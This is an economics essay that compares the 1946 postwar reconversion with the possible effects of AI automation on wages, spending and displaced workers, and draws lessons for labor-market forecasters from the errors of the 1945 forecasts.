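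Credit is also more expensive than it was in 1946, when inflation was higher than the interest rate on a company's loan. By the fall of 2026 even the government was paying as much as 4.8 percent on ten-year bonds, while prices had risen 3.8 percent in a year.

None of this would stop the government from borrowing in a slump, when interest rates usually fall. If AI raised GDP by 10 percent, the same debt would drop from 100 to 91 percent of GDP. Revenue may be the harder problem, because a government that relies mostly on taxing pay would lose revenue if income moved from wages to profits, unless it taxed profits more heavily. In fiscal 2026, revenue from income and payroll taxes rose, but corporate tax revenue fell significantly.

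### Displacement, cheaper goods and new tasks

Economists often analyze automation with Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's framework, which treats production as a list of tasks. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, and this displacement reduces the demand for labor. Automation also makes goods cheaper, so people buy more of them or spend the savings on other things, which raises the demand for labor in the tasks people still do. New tasks also appear, and Acemoglu and Restrepo call the resulting return of work to people the reinstatement effect.

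Suppose an insurance office has 100 claims clerks. If AI takes over 40 percent of their work, the office needs 60. Cheaper policies might then raise sales by a quarter, and the office would need 75. If it also needs 15 people to check the AI's decisions and hear appeals, it employs 90. The other ten have to find work elsewhere, perhaps at firms where customers spend what they save on insurance.

These effects have usually offset each other over time. But *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites research by David Autor and colleagues that found displacement has intensified over the past four decades, and new work has not always been created fast enough to keep up.

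a16z makes the optimistic case from history. Farming employed about a third of American workers in the early 20th century and about 2 percent in 2017, and the rest found other work. Spreadsheets cost the country about a million bookkeepers, but it gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Travel agencies have half the staff they had in 2000, yet their average pay has risen from 87 to 99 percent of the private-sector average. The firm accuses pessimists of assuming that there is a fixed amount of work to do, when people always find new things to want.

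That is a good answer to anyone who thinks demand will run out, but it doesn't address Amodei's worry that AI could do the new jobs too. The evidence from farming is of little help on that question, because tractors couldn't do office work, so people who left farms could find other jobs.

### Wages that rise and then fall

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, studied how wages would change if AI kept taking over tasks. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task a human can. In their model, machines can do every task below a level of complexity that keeps rising. Automation pushes wages down by crowding people into fewer tasks. Investment in machines pushes wages up, because tasks depend on one another and extra machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable.

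| Scenario | How fast AI takes over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise about as fast as output, at roughly 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

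In the model, wages have collapsed when a worker is paid no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same task. With its settings, that is about 64 percent below the starting wage. Output keeps growing after the collapse, by 18 percent a year in the baseline AGI scenario, but nearly all of it goes to the owners of machines.

The speed of automation matters as much as how far it goes. When some tasks always remain for people, the model has two thresholds, at 9 and 18 percent of the remaining tasks automated each year. Below 9 percent, faster automation raises long-run wage growth because it makes everyone more productive. Between the two, wage growth slows because investment can't keep up. At 15 percent a year, wages still grow by 6 percent, but above 18 percent they collapse. These numbers depend on how readily the model's economy saves and builds machines, so the real thresholds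 could be very different. Wages can therefore fall even if AI never takes over every task, as *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes.

Korinek and Suh also find that if land and minerals account for a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, because the shortage of resources slows investment. But if society reserves enough jobs for humans, such as those of judges and priests, they find that wages can keep growing after AI can do everything.

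The bout-of-automation scenario is the closest to 1946, because in both, workers recover thanks to a burst of investment. But the recovery took months in 1946, and it takes most of a decade in the model.

More generally, *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) states that total labor income shrinks toward nothing only if human tasks disappear faster than the remaining human work gains in value. For example, if human tasks shrink by 10 percent a year and the income from each remaining task rises by 12 percent, total labor income grows by 0.8 percent a year (0.90 × 1.12 = 1.008).

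Korinek and Suh's model has no unemployment, because wages fall until firms hire everyone. Spending can't fall short either, because a single household earns all the wages and owns all the machines. In practice, most wages and most profits go to different people, and employers rarely cut pay by much, so a fall in the demand for labor would probably cause some job losses.

### An illustration: when wages become profits

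Suppose AI lets firms produce the same output with fewer workers, so that wages fall by $100 and profits rise by $100. If workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners spend 40 cents, workers will spend $90 less and owners $40 more, so total spending will fall by $50 before investment responds. These numbers are invented, and the next table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Workers' spending | Owners' spending | Other spending | Total |
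|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −90 | +40 | 0 | −50 |
| Owners spend 60 cents of each dollar | −90 | +60 | 0 | −30 |
| Firms pass half the savings on as lower prices, and buyers spend 80 percent of the gain | −90 | +20 | +40 | −30 |
| New tasks for people halve the shift from wages to profits | −45 | +20 | 0 | −25 |
| The government moves 60 of the profits to workers | −36 | +16 | 0 | −20 |
| Firms invest 50 more | −90 | +40 | +50 | 0 |

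In this example, 100 of income moves from workers to owners. Owners save 60 of it and workers save 10 less, so total saving rises by 50 and consumer spending falls by 50. Without government action, only investment can close that gap. If firms borrow the 50 and spend it on buildings and machines, total spending doesn't change. The government could also close the gap by moving all 100 back to workers, or by borrowing the 50 and spending it.

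If nothing closes the gap, it grows, because firms that sell less lay off more people. The 1945 forecasters' multiplier of 1.42 would turn a fall in spending of 50 into one of 71. The gap also grows if AI raises output. Suppose profits rise by 200 while wages fall by 100. Households spend 10 less, because the lost wages cut their spending by 90 and the added profits raise it by 80. Firms have 100 more to sell, so 110 goes unsold unless somebody invests or the government buys.

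The size of the gap in spending depends on how much income moves from wages to profits. If 3 percent of GDP moved, spending would at first fall by 1.5 percent of GDP, or nearly $500 billion a year. The government's cuts in 1945–46 equaled 30 percent of GNP, about 20 times as large a share. So the country wouldn't need a boom on the scale of 1946 to make up the lost spending. But the new spending would still have to create work for people, and in 1946 there was little doubt that it would.

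### How likely is a slump in demand?

In February 2026, James Van Geelen of Citrini Research and the entrepreneur Alap Shah made this fear famous on Wall Street with an essay called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". They imagined AI that raised profits greatly but was disastrous for demand (Fortune, 2026). The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that the essay ignored basic macroeconomics, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Economists usually reply that profits are income too. Owners who don't spend them lend or invest them, and if they offer more savings than anyone wants to borrow, interest rates fall until someone borrows the rest.

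*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) finds almost no gap. In its calibration, each dollar of extra profit from AI lowers spending by 0.36 cents, against 50 cents in the illustration. If AI profits reached 10 percent of GDP, the gap would be less than 0.04 percent of GDP. The gap is tiny, even though owners add only about 1.6 cents of demand per dollar, because exposed workers lose only 2.5 cents of income for each dollar of AI profit, compared with a whole dollar in the illustration. The two can be reconciled if AI firms earn most of their profits from new products and only a little from cutting other firms' wage bills. Nobody yet knows how profits will divide between these two sources, and this matters more than exactly how much the rich spend.

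Firms are unlikely to prevent a gap in spending by holding back on automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show why with a model in which every firm can see the danger. Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI does the same task for $30, which saves $70. Displaced workers replace 30 percent of their lost income and spend half of what they earn on the industry's products, so each layoff costs the industry $35 in sales (0.5 × 0.7 × $100). With ten firms, the one that makes the layoff loses only $3.50 of those sales. It gains $66.50 while the industry as a whole gains $35, so it automates 1.9 times as many tasks as would be best for all ten firms together.

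They conclude that only a tax on automation corrects this. A universal basic income, for example, doesn't change what a firm saves by replacing a worker. The basic model assumes that AI doesn't raise output and that owners buy nothing from the industry, but the effect survives when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax both assumptions. By their formula, a benefit paid only to displaced workers would also shrink the loss in sales, since it replaces more of those workers' income. A model of one industry can't show that spending would fall across the whole economy.

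*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) does model the whole economy. In the model, workers spend everything they earn, while owners value wealth for its own sake and save much of any extra income. AI gradually raises the owners' share of income from 40 to 43 percent, and raises potential output by 10 percent. If the central bank leaves the real interest rate alone, output ends up about 7 percent below where it started (0.40/0.43 = 0.93), because workers spend less and firms that expect weak sales don't invest more. Fornaro and Wolf stress that they aren't predicting this fall in output. If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, investment leads a boom in output, and workers' consumption falls at first but later passes its starting level.

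Two things could stop the central bank from doing this. At first, full employment requires real wages to fall. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so prices have to rise instead. Inflation was already 3.8 percent in October 2026, so the Federal Reserve might be reluctant to allow more. Later, weak spending by workers could push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, and the central bank can't easily cut rates that far.

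Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend subsidizing employment or cutting taxes on labor, which would make workers cheaper to hire and raise their income. A subsidy worth 1 percent of GDP would cost about $320 billion a year. Borrowing the money would raise the deficit from 6.2 to 7.2 percent of GDP, but the government could instead tax some of the extra profits.

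## Could workers displaced by AI move as quickly as workers did in 1946?

People who lose their jobs to AI would probably take longer to find new ones than war workers did in 1946, even if spending created enough jobs for all of them. In the work histories that Fujita and colleagues studied, seven in ten workers laid off around the end of the war went straight to another employer. They had known that war jobs would end, and most of the work available in 1946 was the kind people had done before the war.

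### Why war workers could move easily

A riveter in an aircraft plant could expect the job to end with the war. Quits rose toward the end of the war, which suggests that some people went looking for peacetime work early. An insurance clerk in 2026 can't plan this way, because nobody knows whether AI will take over the job next year, in ten years or never. A clerk who leaves early may give up a good job unnecessarily, and one who retrains may choose an occupation that AI takes over next.

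The economy was also going back to something like its old shape. Fujita and colleagues reproduce figures from Joseph Hubbard's 1947 study of reconversion:

| Share of nonfarm jobs, percent | 1939 | 1944 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 33.2 | 43.1 | 36.3 |
| Trade | 21.8 | 17.7 | 19.6 |
| Construction | 5.8 | 1.7 | 4.9 |

A carpenter who had spent the war building ships could go back to building houses, but someone whose work AI takes over may have no earlier job to return to. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) reports that secretarial, billing and similar office jobs have fallen by more than half since 1990 as a share of all American jobs, so a secretary laid off in 1995 had no boom in secretarial work to wait for.

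Still, many of the people most exposed to AI are better placed than most to change jobs. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, scored occupations on workers' savings, age, local population density, and how well their skills carry over to growing occupations. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million have jobs that score above the median, including software developers, lawyers and financial managers. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative work, have jobs that score in the bottom quarter, and about 86 percent of them are women.

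Manning and colleagues built the score from studies of ordinary layoffs, in which a person loses a job while demand for related occupations holds up. They warn that it may not apply if AI affects a cluster of related occupations at once. A payroll clerk's skills carry over best to bookkeeping and billing, and AI can do much of that work too. Lawyers and programmers could have the same problem. Their savings would still help them, but their transferable skills would help little if every employer that used those skills needed them less.

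### Fast change and slow change

American jobs changed much faster in 1946 than they ever have because of new technology. Deming and colleagues find that farming's share of employment fell by about 4 percentage points a decade between 1880 and 1970. Manufacturing has declined at a similar pace since 2000, according to *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), a study of how American workers and towns coped with Chinese competition.

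| Change | Share at the start | Share at the end | Points lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| War work, fiscal 1945 to 1946 | 39.2% of the labor force | 8.9% | 30 |
| Farming, 1880 to 1970 | More than 40% of jobs | About 3% | 0.4 |
| Manufacturing, 2000 to 2019 | 14.2% of jobs | 9.2% | 0.3 |

Goldman Sachs' *How will AI affect the US labor market* projects in its base case that AI will displace 6 to 7 percent of workers over about ten years. This pace is clearly closer to the slow changes in the table than to 1946, although the figure counts people who lose jobs, not the net fall in an occupation.

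The slowest change in the table hurt a great many people, though, while the fastest did little lasting harm. When an occupation shrinks over a generation, some workers can retire and their children can do something else. But when a factory closes, everyone there loses their job at once, even if the national total is falling slowly. Quartz's *Manufacturing's Collapse Offers a Grim Playbook for AI's White-Collar Disruption* describes how manufacturing jobs fell from 19.6 million in 1979 to 11.5 million in 2009 in five collapses, each tied to a recession.

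The shock of 1945 also ended. A welder who moved to a construction firm didn't have to worry that demobilization would cut jobs there next. AI is still improving, so someone who leaves a job exposed to it may have to move again a few years later.

Deming and colleagues expected AI's effects to unfold over many decades, as those of steam and electricity did. Twenty years after Edison's light bulb, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting. But AI needs no new wiring, and nearly 50 percent of American workers already use it, according to research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. Employers still have to reorganize work around AI before it replaces many people, which could take much longer than getting staff to try it.

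### Chinese imports after 2000

American workers moved to new jobs much less easily when Chinese imports surged. China's exports of manufactured goods grew quickly in the 1990s, and faster still after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Many economists expected only modest effects on American jobs because they assumed that factory workers would move to other industries or towns, which would spread the losses thinly across the country. But *The China shock*, a 2016 review by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, reported that wages and labor force participation stayed low, and unemployment stayed high, for at least a decade in areas whose factories competed with the imports.

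The researchers compare commuting zones, areas where most residents both live and work. They score each zone's exposure to Chinese imports based on what its industries made before the surge. If imports of Chinese furniture soar, a zone where 10 percent of workers make furniture scores higher than one where 1 percent do. Imports can also rise because Americans want more furniture, and that demand would help local factories. To exclude this effect, the researchers use only the part of the growth predictable from China's sales to other rich countries, since that part probably reflects China's growing capacity.

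The shock was small nationally. Daron Acemoglu, Autor and three colleagues estimated in 2016 that it cost 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. That is at most 200,000 a year, far fewer than American employers lay off in an ordinary month. The damage was severe because it was concentrated in particular towns and among people who had few other local jobs available.

In the 2025 study, Autor and colleagues used Census Bureau records to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019, which let them separate the effects on places from the effects on people. They found that the places recovered. The summary in NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* compares zones whose exposure differed by one standard deviation, a typical difference. For every 100,000 working-age residents in 2000, the more exposed zone had gained about 3,500 more jobs outside manufacturing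 by 2019 than the less exposed zone, and about 2,000 more jobs in total, which implies that it lost about 1,500 more factory jobs. Most of the rapid growth came after 2014.

The people who worked in the factories in 2000 mostly missed out on this recovery. Their moves into other industries account for only about a tenth of the growth in jobs outside manufacturing. Young people starting work and immigrants in their first American jobs made up much of the rest, often in low-paying industries such as retail and hospitality. Compared with similar workers elsewhere, the former factory workers were more likely to have no job or a worse-paid one, and less likely to have moved away. The best-paid third had nearly caught up by 2019, but the others had not.

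The method compares exposed zones with less exposed ones, so by itself it can't show whether trade with China raised or lowered employment nationwide. Cheaper imports also helped shoppers everywhere. Other researchers found smaller losses in Germany and Switzerland, which sold much more to China. In Japan, areas that specialized in industries with large import growth gained jobs, partly because their factories could buy cheap Chinese parts. Studies of the United States have not found a similar gain.

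*AI versus the China Shock*, from the think tank EIG, argues that the comparison should make people less worried about AI, because Chinese competition hit a few manufacturing industries hard and left most American workers untouched. This is a good point about places. If a hundred towns each lose 5 percent of their jobs, their shops and schools will cope better than those of ten towns that each lose half. But it is less reassuring about occupations. A furniture maker could at least try to get office work, which Chinese imports had not affected, while an office clerk who loses a job to AI will find other offices using it too.

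In an interview excerpted by MIT, Autor pointed out another difference between AI and Chinese competition. Chinese competition was all bad for American firms, because it forced down the prices they could charge. AI can make firms more productive, so they will want to use it, and Autor thinks it could be more disruptive for workers. But a firm that is doing well can hire people for other work, unlike a bankrupt furniture factory.

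The forecasters of 1945 were too pessimistic because they underestimated how much households and firms would buy. Trade economists overestimated how easily people would change jobs and towns, which made them too optimistic. Someone who learned only from 1945 would expect new jobs to appear after a shock. They could be right about that but might still be wrong about who would get the jobs.

### What losing a job costs

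In their classic 1993 study of displaced workers, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed Pennsylvanians who lost jobs at shrinking employers in the early 1980s after at least six years there. Six years later, these workers were still earning about 25 percent less than they would have if they had kept their jobs, judging by the pay of similar workers who did.

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study men aged 50 or under who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years with the same employer. Over the next 20 years, these men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old pay if unemployment was below 6 percent when they lost the job, and 2.8 years' pay if it was above 8 percent. For a man earning $60,000, those losses are $84,000 and $168,000. These figures discount future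 pay by 5 percent a year, because money later is worth less than money now.

These figures don't apply to everyone who is laid off. Employers lay off about 7 percent of workers every quarter, and Davis and von Wachter think many of these job losses do little harm. People who have spent years at one firm lose the most. Few war workers had, since many of their plants were new, which may help explain why they lost less. An accounts clerk with 15 years at the same company has more in common with the Pennsylvania workers than with the war workers.

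Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists followed more than 20,000 people to study the effects of losing a job to technology. They counted workers as displaced by technology if they lost jobs in the occupations that technology was shrinking fastest. Over the following ten years, these workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Many had moved to more routine work. Losses were about half as large for younger, college-educated and urban workers, who changed occupations more readily.

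Workers who took vocational or technical courses within three years of losing their jobs had slightly higher wage growth, by about 2 points over the decade. Workers chose whether to enroll, so some of that gain may reflect differences between those who did and those who didn't. Better evidence comes from programs that train people for a specific industry that is already hiring. Quartz reports earnings gains of 11 to 40 percent from such programs. One of them, Project QUEST, trained people for health care jobs and was still raising their pay by more than $5,000 a year nine years after they enrolled. Anyone designing a similar program for people displaced by AI would have to guess which jobs will still need people.

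### The first workers to leave AI-exposed jobs

In October 2026 Goldman published its first results on people who had lost jobs in AI-exposed occupations since 2025. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that these workers took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for people aged 35 or over and three weeks for younger people.

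These early results come from a government survey in January 2026. Hardly anyone who lost a job in 2025 had been out of work for a full year by then, so the one-year figure must be based on few people or on extrapolation. The data also show only that people left exposed occupations, not that AI took their jobs. Some of them probably lost their jobs because of the slump in technology hiring.

Other evidence suggests more turnover among experienced workers. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 working in exposed occupations rose, but unemployment among graduates from those occupations also rose, by 0.55 percentage points.

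The same government survey allows a rough comparison with 1945. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers people who had held their jobs for at least three years and lost them for any reason like a plant closing or an employer abolishing their position.

| Percent of displaced workers | Laid off around the end of the war, 12 months later | Displaced in 2023–25, in January 2026 |
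|---|---|---|
| Working | 85.9 | 66.1 |
| Looking for work | 3.8 | 18.3 |
| Out of the labor force | 10.3 | 15.7 |

The table exaggerates the difference because the 1945 sample leaves out people who never found another job, while some in the recent group had lost their jobs only weeks earlier. But these sampling differences probably don't explain all of the nearly fivefold gap in the share looking for work. National unemployment doesn't explain it either, since the rate was 4.1 percent in August 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), about the same as the peak of 4.2 percent in spring 1946.

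Recently displaced workers have also taken pay cuts more often. Among those who had lost a full-time job and found another, about 49 percent were earning at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier. Many war workers also took large pay cuts in 1946, but from unusually high wartime pay.

### People who stop looking

Many of the millions of people who left the labor force in 1946 wanted to leave. A 58-year-old clerk who stops looking for work after a year of rejections also leaves the labor force, and the unemployment rate excludes that clerk just as it excludes a veteran who goes to college.

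Suppose AI displaced 5 million experienced workers and they fared like the recent group in the table. About 900,000 would be looking for work, raising the unemployment rate by roughly half a percentage point. Another 800,000 would be out of the labor force, so the rate would count only about half of those without work. Some of the 800,000 would have retired happily, but the unemployment rate doesn't measure how many.

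The Chinese import shock shows that job losses can lead people to leave the labor force on a large scale. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that people leaving the labor force accounted for about three-quarters of the fall in the employed share of working-age people in exposed areas, while higher unemployment accounted for only a quarter. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs is a better measure of harm than the unemployment rate, because most people that age are too old for college and too young to retire.

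Few people who lose jobs to AI would have anything like the support that veterans had, which required only their discharge papers. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program the United States set up more than 60 years ago for workers who lost jobs to imports, failed to reach many of them, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Workers had to show that foreign trade had contributed to their layoffs. Proving that AI contributed to a layoff would be even harder, especially for someone whose employer gave the work to colleagues who use it.

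### People who were never hired

Nothing in 1946 resembles the situation of young people who can't get a first job because employers have stopped hiring beginners. Many young men were outside the labor force that year, but they were studying, and employers wanted them when they finished. Studies of displaced workers don't help either, because they cover only people who have lost a job.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI might affect beginners first because junior staff often do work that follows set procedures and is easy to check, such as summarizing documents or writing simple code. AI does this work well, and it also makes senior staff more productive. People become senior by doing junior work, though, so a law firm that stops hiring junior lawyers saves money now but may struggle to find experienced ones in ten years.

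People who begin work in a recession earn less for years afterward. In *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, Huckfeldt (2022) attributes both this and the higher cost of losing a job in a recession to employers in skilled occupations becoming choosier about whom they hire. If AI makes employers choosier about beginners, young people could face something like a recession even while the rest of the economy does well.

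The closest precedent is again Chinese competition. Factory employment in the areas exposed to it fell mainly because fewer young men without college degrees started factory jobs, not because older workers left. Those young men weren't laid off, and neither was a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a coffee shop. Young people can adapt in ways that older workers can't, and Goldman finds that students are choosing majors that lead to jobs less exposed to AI. That will help them only if they guess correctly what AI will be able to do by the time they graduate.

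### Which AI transitions would look like 1946?

An AI transition would look most like 1946 if it came as one sharp change in a few kinds of work while other employers were short of workers. Suppose a bank replaces 500 loan processors with AI in a city where hospitals and builders can't fill their vacancies. Many of the processors have been in the job for only two or three years and did other work before. The bank gives them six months' notice and good severance pay, and some of the older ones retire. Most of the others could be working again within a few months.

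Displaced workers could also move more quickly if AI made skilled work easier to enter. In *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'*, Gardels describes Autor's view that AI could let nurses, for example, do some of what only doctors can do now. A displaced office worker who could train for such a job would have work to move into, as war workers did.

The transition would look least like 1946 if AI kept getting better at many kinds of office work at once. Employers might first stop hiring beginners, then lay off experienced staff when sales fell. Those laid off would have spent years at one firm, and the jobs most like their old ones would be disappearing too. A recession would make this worse, because firms cut routine jobs most heavily when business is bad. Goldman found that in past recessions the gap in time unemployed between workers displaced by technology and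 other displaced workers grew by about three weeks, and the gap in their risk of leaving the labor force grew by five percentage points. With unemployment near 4 percent, employers and workers have not yet faced a recession combined with such broad displacement by AI.

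## What should forecasters of AI and jobs do differently?

Between 1946 and 1949, economists argued about why the forecasts of 1945 had failed and how to make better ones. Much of their advice applies to forecasting AI's effect on jobs. They disagreed most about whether forecasters needed better models or better judgment.

### Models or judgment?

Klein thought forecasting had to become a science. In his comments on Sapir's review, he argued that if only an artist can use a forecasting tool, the government should look for another tool. Two people using the same method should get the same answer. He wrote equations for how households and firms behave, estimated them from past data, and measured how far the economy had departed from them in past years.

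Klein's forecasts had two main sources of error. He had only about 20 years of data, so he could estimate his equations only roughly, and strikes, new industries and other surprises made people depart from their habits. In some of his models the two errors were about equally large. He could combine them to give the probability that GNP would fall within a range, for example a 70 percent chance that it would be between $157 billion and $183 billion. If full employment required $195 billion, the government should stimulate the economy, because the whole range was too low. If the range included $195 billion and preparing cost little, the government should prepare for both the worst inflation and the worst slump within the range.

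Sapir also wanted ranges, but he thought forecasting was then more of an art than a science. He recommended using several sets of assumptions about taxes, prices and wages, and studying particular parts of the economy closely, as Woytinsky had done for the labor market.

Morris Copeland, another economist who commented on the review, thought models only looked objective, because someone has to choose the model and guess the future autonomous spending that goes into it. He warned that a model can give a forecaster "a false sense of security" and a reason to stop looking at other facts. He wanted forecasters to judge every item directly and use a model to check that the items fit together.

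Hagen sided with Klein, but he thought better surveys of firms' investment plans might be the most useful step. Firms have to plan factories before they build them, so forecasters can ask about those plans. Firms do change their plans, but forecasters who compared plans with results over several years could learn how much to adjust the survey answers.

The events of 1946 support Copeland best, since the forecasters' biggest errors were in the spending they had estimated with equations. But they had also used judgment, for example when they allowed only $2 billion for pent-up demand and wartime savings. Rufus Tucker's January 1945 projection, which relied much less on formulas, came within 2 percent of actual consumer spending in fiscal 1946. Yet his GNP figure was $10.5 billion too high, almost as far off as Hagen's, which was $11.1 billion too low.

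### Why one year couldn't settle it

Hagen compared the episode to a bet on the first football game after the war. One person will pick the winner, but that doesn't show that their method is better. In his reply to comments by Woytinsky and colleagues, he called the evidence against his method a "non-random sample of one forecast".

Klein's forecast for 1946 was good, but Christ (1951) reported in *A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947* that the consumption equation in one of Klein's models underestimated consumer spending by about 15 percent in 1946 and 16 percent in 1947. Klein replied that Christ's data were faulty and that his own forecast of 1946 output had been roughly right. He agreed that his 1947 forecast was too low, because households were spending far more than their prewar habits implied.

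Christ revised the model and tested it on 1948. He compared its forecasts with two naive rules, one that nothing would change from 1947 and one that the previous year's change would repeat. Each rule beat the model on 7 of the 13 figures he tested. Christ thought the model could still be more useful, because a naive rule can't estimate the effect of a policy change.

Everyone who uses ratings of exposure to AI gets the same answer, as with the equations of 1945, but the ratings leave out a great deal. The *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit probabilities for future events, collects forecasts that add judgment. Teachers have high exposure ratings, but the median forecast is for their number to fall by only about 3 percent by 2035, because forecasters expect schools and parents to want a person in the classroom. Warehouse workers have low ratings,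 but forecasters expect robots to take over more of their work, and the median forecast for laborers and movers is a fall of 6.5 percent. These judgments could be wrong, but people can check the reasons behind them.

### Ranges and stated assumptions

Hagen's two projections for early 1946 were the same. A wide range would have been more useful, though less quotable. As of December 2026, the median Metaculus forecast is that American employment will be 2.2 percent lower in 2035 than in 2025. The forecasters see a one in four chance that it will be more than 11.3 percent lower, and a one in four chance that it will be more than 4.5 percent higher. Applied to today's employment of about 163 million, the middle half of the forecast runs from about 18 million fewer jobs to about 7 million more.

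Klein's advice to prepare for both ends works for a range like that. For example, longer unemployment benefits that start automatically when unemployment passes 6 percent would cost almost nothing if unemployment stayed at 4 percent. Copeland thought economists spent too much effort forecasting the exact level of activity a year and a half ahead, which was the hardest forecast to make and the least useful. He thought it was easier to say how deep a slump the government should be ready for, or which way business would move over the next nine months.

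The forecasters of 1945 also assumed only one set of policies. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) offers a better method. It collected forecasts of the economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress from economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, unusually accurate forecasters and the general public. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Each person also gave the probability of each scenario, so readers can judge separately how likely a scenario is and what would follow from it. In his conditional forecast of 1943, Samuelson said the condition was unlikely but gave no probability.

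The average economist gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which worked on the study. In that scenario, the median economist expected labor force participation to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050, and AI to cause about half of the fall. The 80 percent range for 2050 was 45.5 to 61 percent. The survey ended in February 2026, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so the same economists might now give the rapid scenario a higher chance.

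Respondents also estimated what each of six policies would do if the government adopted it alone. Economists thought retraining would raise participation by about one percentage point in the rapid scenario and a universal basic income would lower it by two. They gave retraining only a 10 percent chance of becoming policy, so a forecast that assumes retraining would be misleading unless it also reported that probability.

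With this design, Karger and colleagues also found that most of the experts' disagreement over long-run outcomes came from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it from different views of how fast AI would improve. Better tests of AI's abilities would therefore leave much of the argument about jobs unsettled.

### Don't leave unemployment until last

Forecasting unemployment by subtracting employment from the labor force is as error-prone today as it was in 1945. Suppose the true labor force is 170 million and the true unemployment rate is 4.5 percent. The table shows what a forecaster would get with 2 percent errors in the labor force and employment figures.

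| Errors | Labor force, millions | Employment, millions | Unemployed, millions | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170.0 | 162.4 | 7.6 | 4.5% |
| Labor force too high, employment too low | 173.4 | 159.1 | 14.3 | 8.2% |
| Both too high | 173.4 | 165.6 | 7.8 | 4.5% |
| Labor force too low, employment too high | 166.6 | 165.6 | 1.0 | 0.6% |

Small errors can therefore lead a forecast to show a deep recession or an impossible boom in an ordinary year. If the two errors were independent and each was typically 2 percent, the unemployment forecast would typically be off by about 4.7 million people, or 2.8 percentage points.

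Readers of job forecasts can make the same mistake. The median Metaculus forecast of 2.2 percent fewer jobs in 2035 doesn't imply a particular unemployment rate. With that job loss, unemployment would rise from 4.2 percent to about 9 percent if the labor force grew by 3 percent, but only to 4.4 percent if the labor force shrank by 2 percent.

Woytinsky avoided subtraction by looking at how people moved in and out of work. He measured an unemployed person's chance of finding a job in a given week by dividing the number of people hired that week by the number who were unemployed at its start or lost a job during it. Gerhard Colm, who presented a paper at the same conference, objected that this ignored the risk of being fired. The chance is 5/6 with 10 million unemployed and 50 million people changing jobs (50/60), and also with 1 million unemployed and 5 million changing jobs, though the second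 economy is clearly healthier.

A forecaster can meet Colm's objection by using both flows. Unemployment is steady when as many people enter it as leave it, which gives:

Unemployment rate = s / (s + f)

If 1 percent of workers become unemployed each month and 25 percent of unemployed people find work, unemployment settles at 3.8 percent, or 1/(1 + 25). If hiring slows so that only 12.5 percent of unemployed people find work each month, it settles at 7.4 percent, or 1/(1 + 12.5), even though layoffs haven't risen. Since the payroll evidence on AI so far points mainly to reduced hiring, a forecaster who counts only layoffs could miss most of the effect.

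The formula leaves out people who enter or leave the labor force, so they need a separate forecast. In the rapid scenario, economists expected an unemployment rate of only 6 percent, but they also expected a large fall in labor force participation. Woytinsky pointed out that the labor force can also grow in a slump, because when a family's main earner loses a job, a spouse or teenage child may start looking for one. A manager's layoff can add two people to the unemployed if the manager's husband also starts looking for work, or none if the manager retires early.

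Surveys could help forecasters predict hiring if they were used as Hagen suggested. The 1945 forecasters had one survey of manufacturers' plans and no record of how much firms usually revised them. Forecasters who survey employers about AI today could return a year later, compare each firm's plans with its payroll, and use the difference to adjust the plans reported in the next survey.

### Look at what people own and owe

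The models of 1945 had no term for savings, and Clayton Gehman listed other omissions, including stocks of goods, factory capacity and the supply of money, and who held each. Clark Warburton, another economist who commented on Hagen's paper, compared the forecasters' neglect of money to predicting a harvest by measuring roots and stalks while ignoring the rain.

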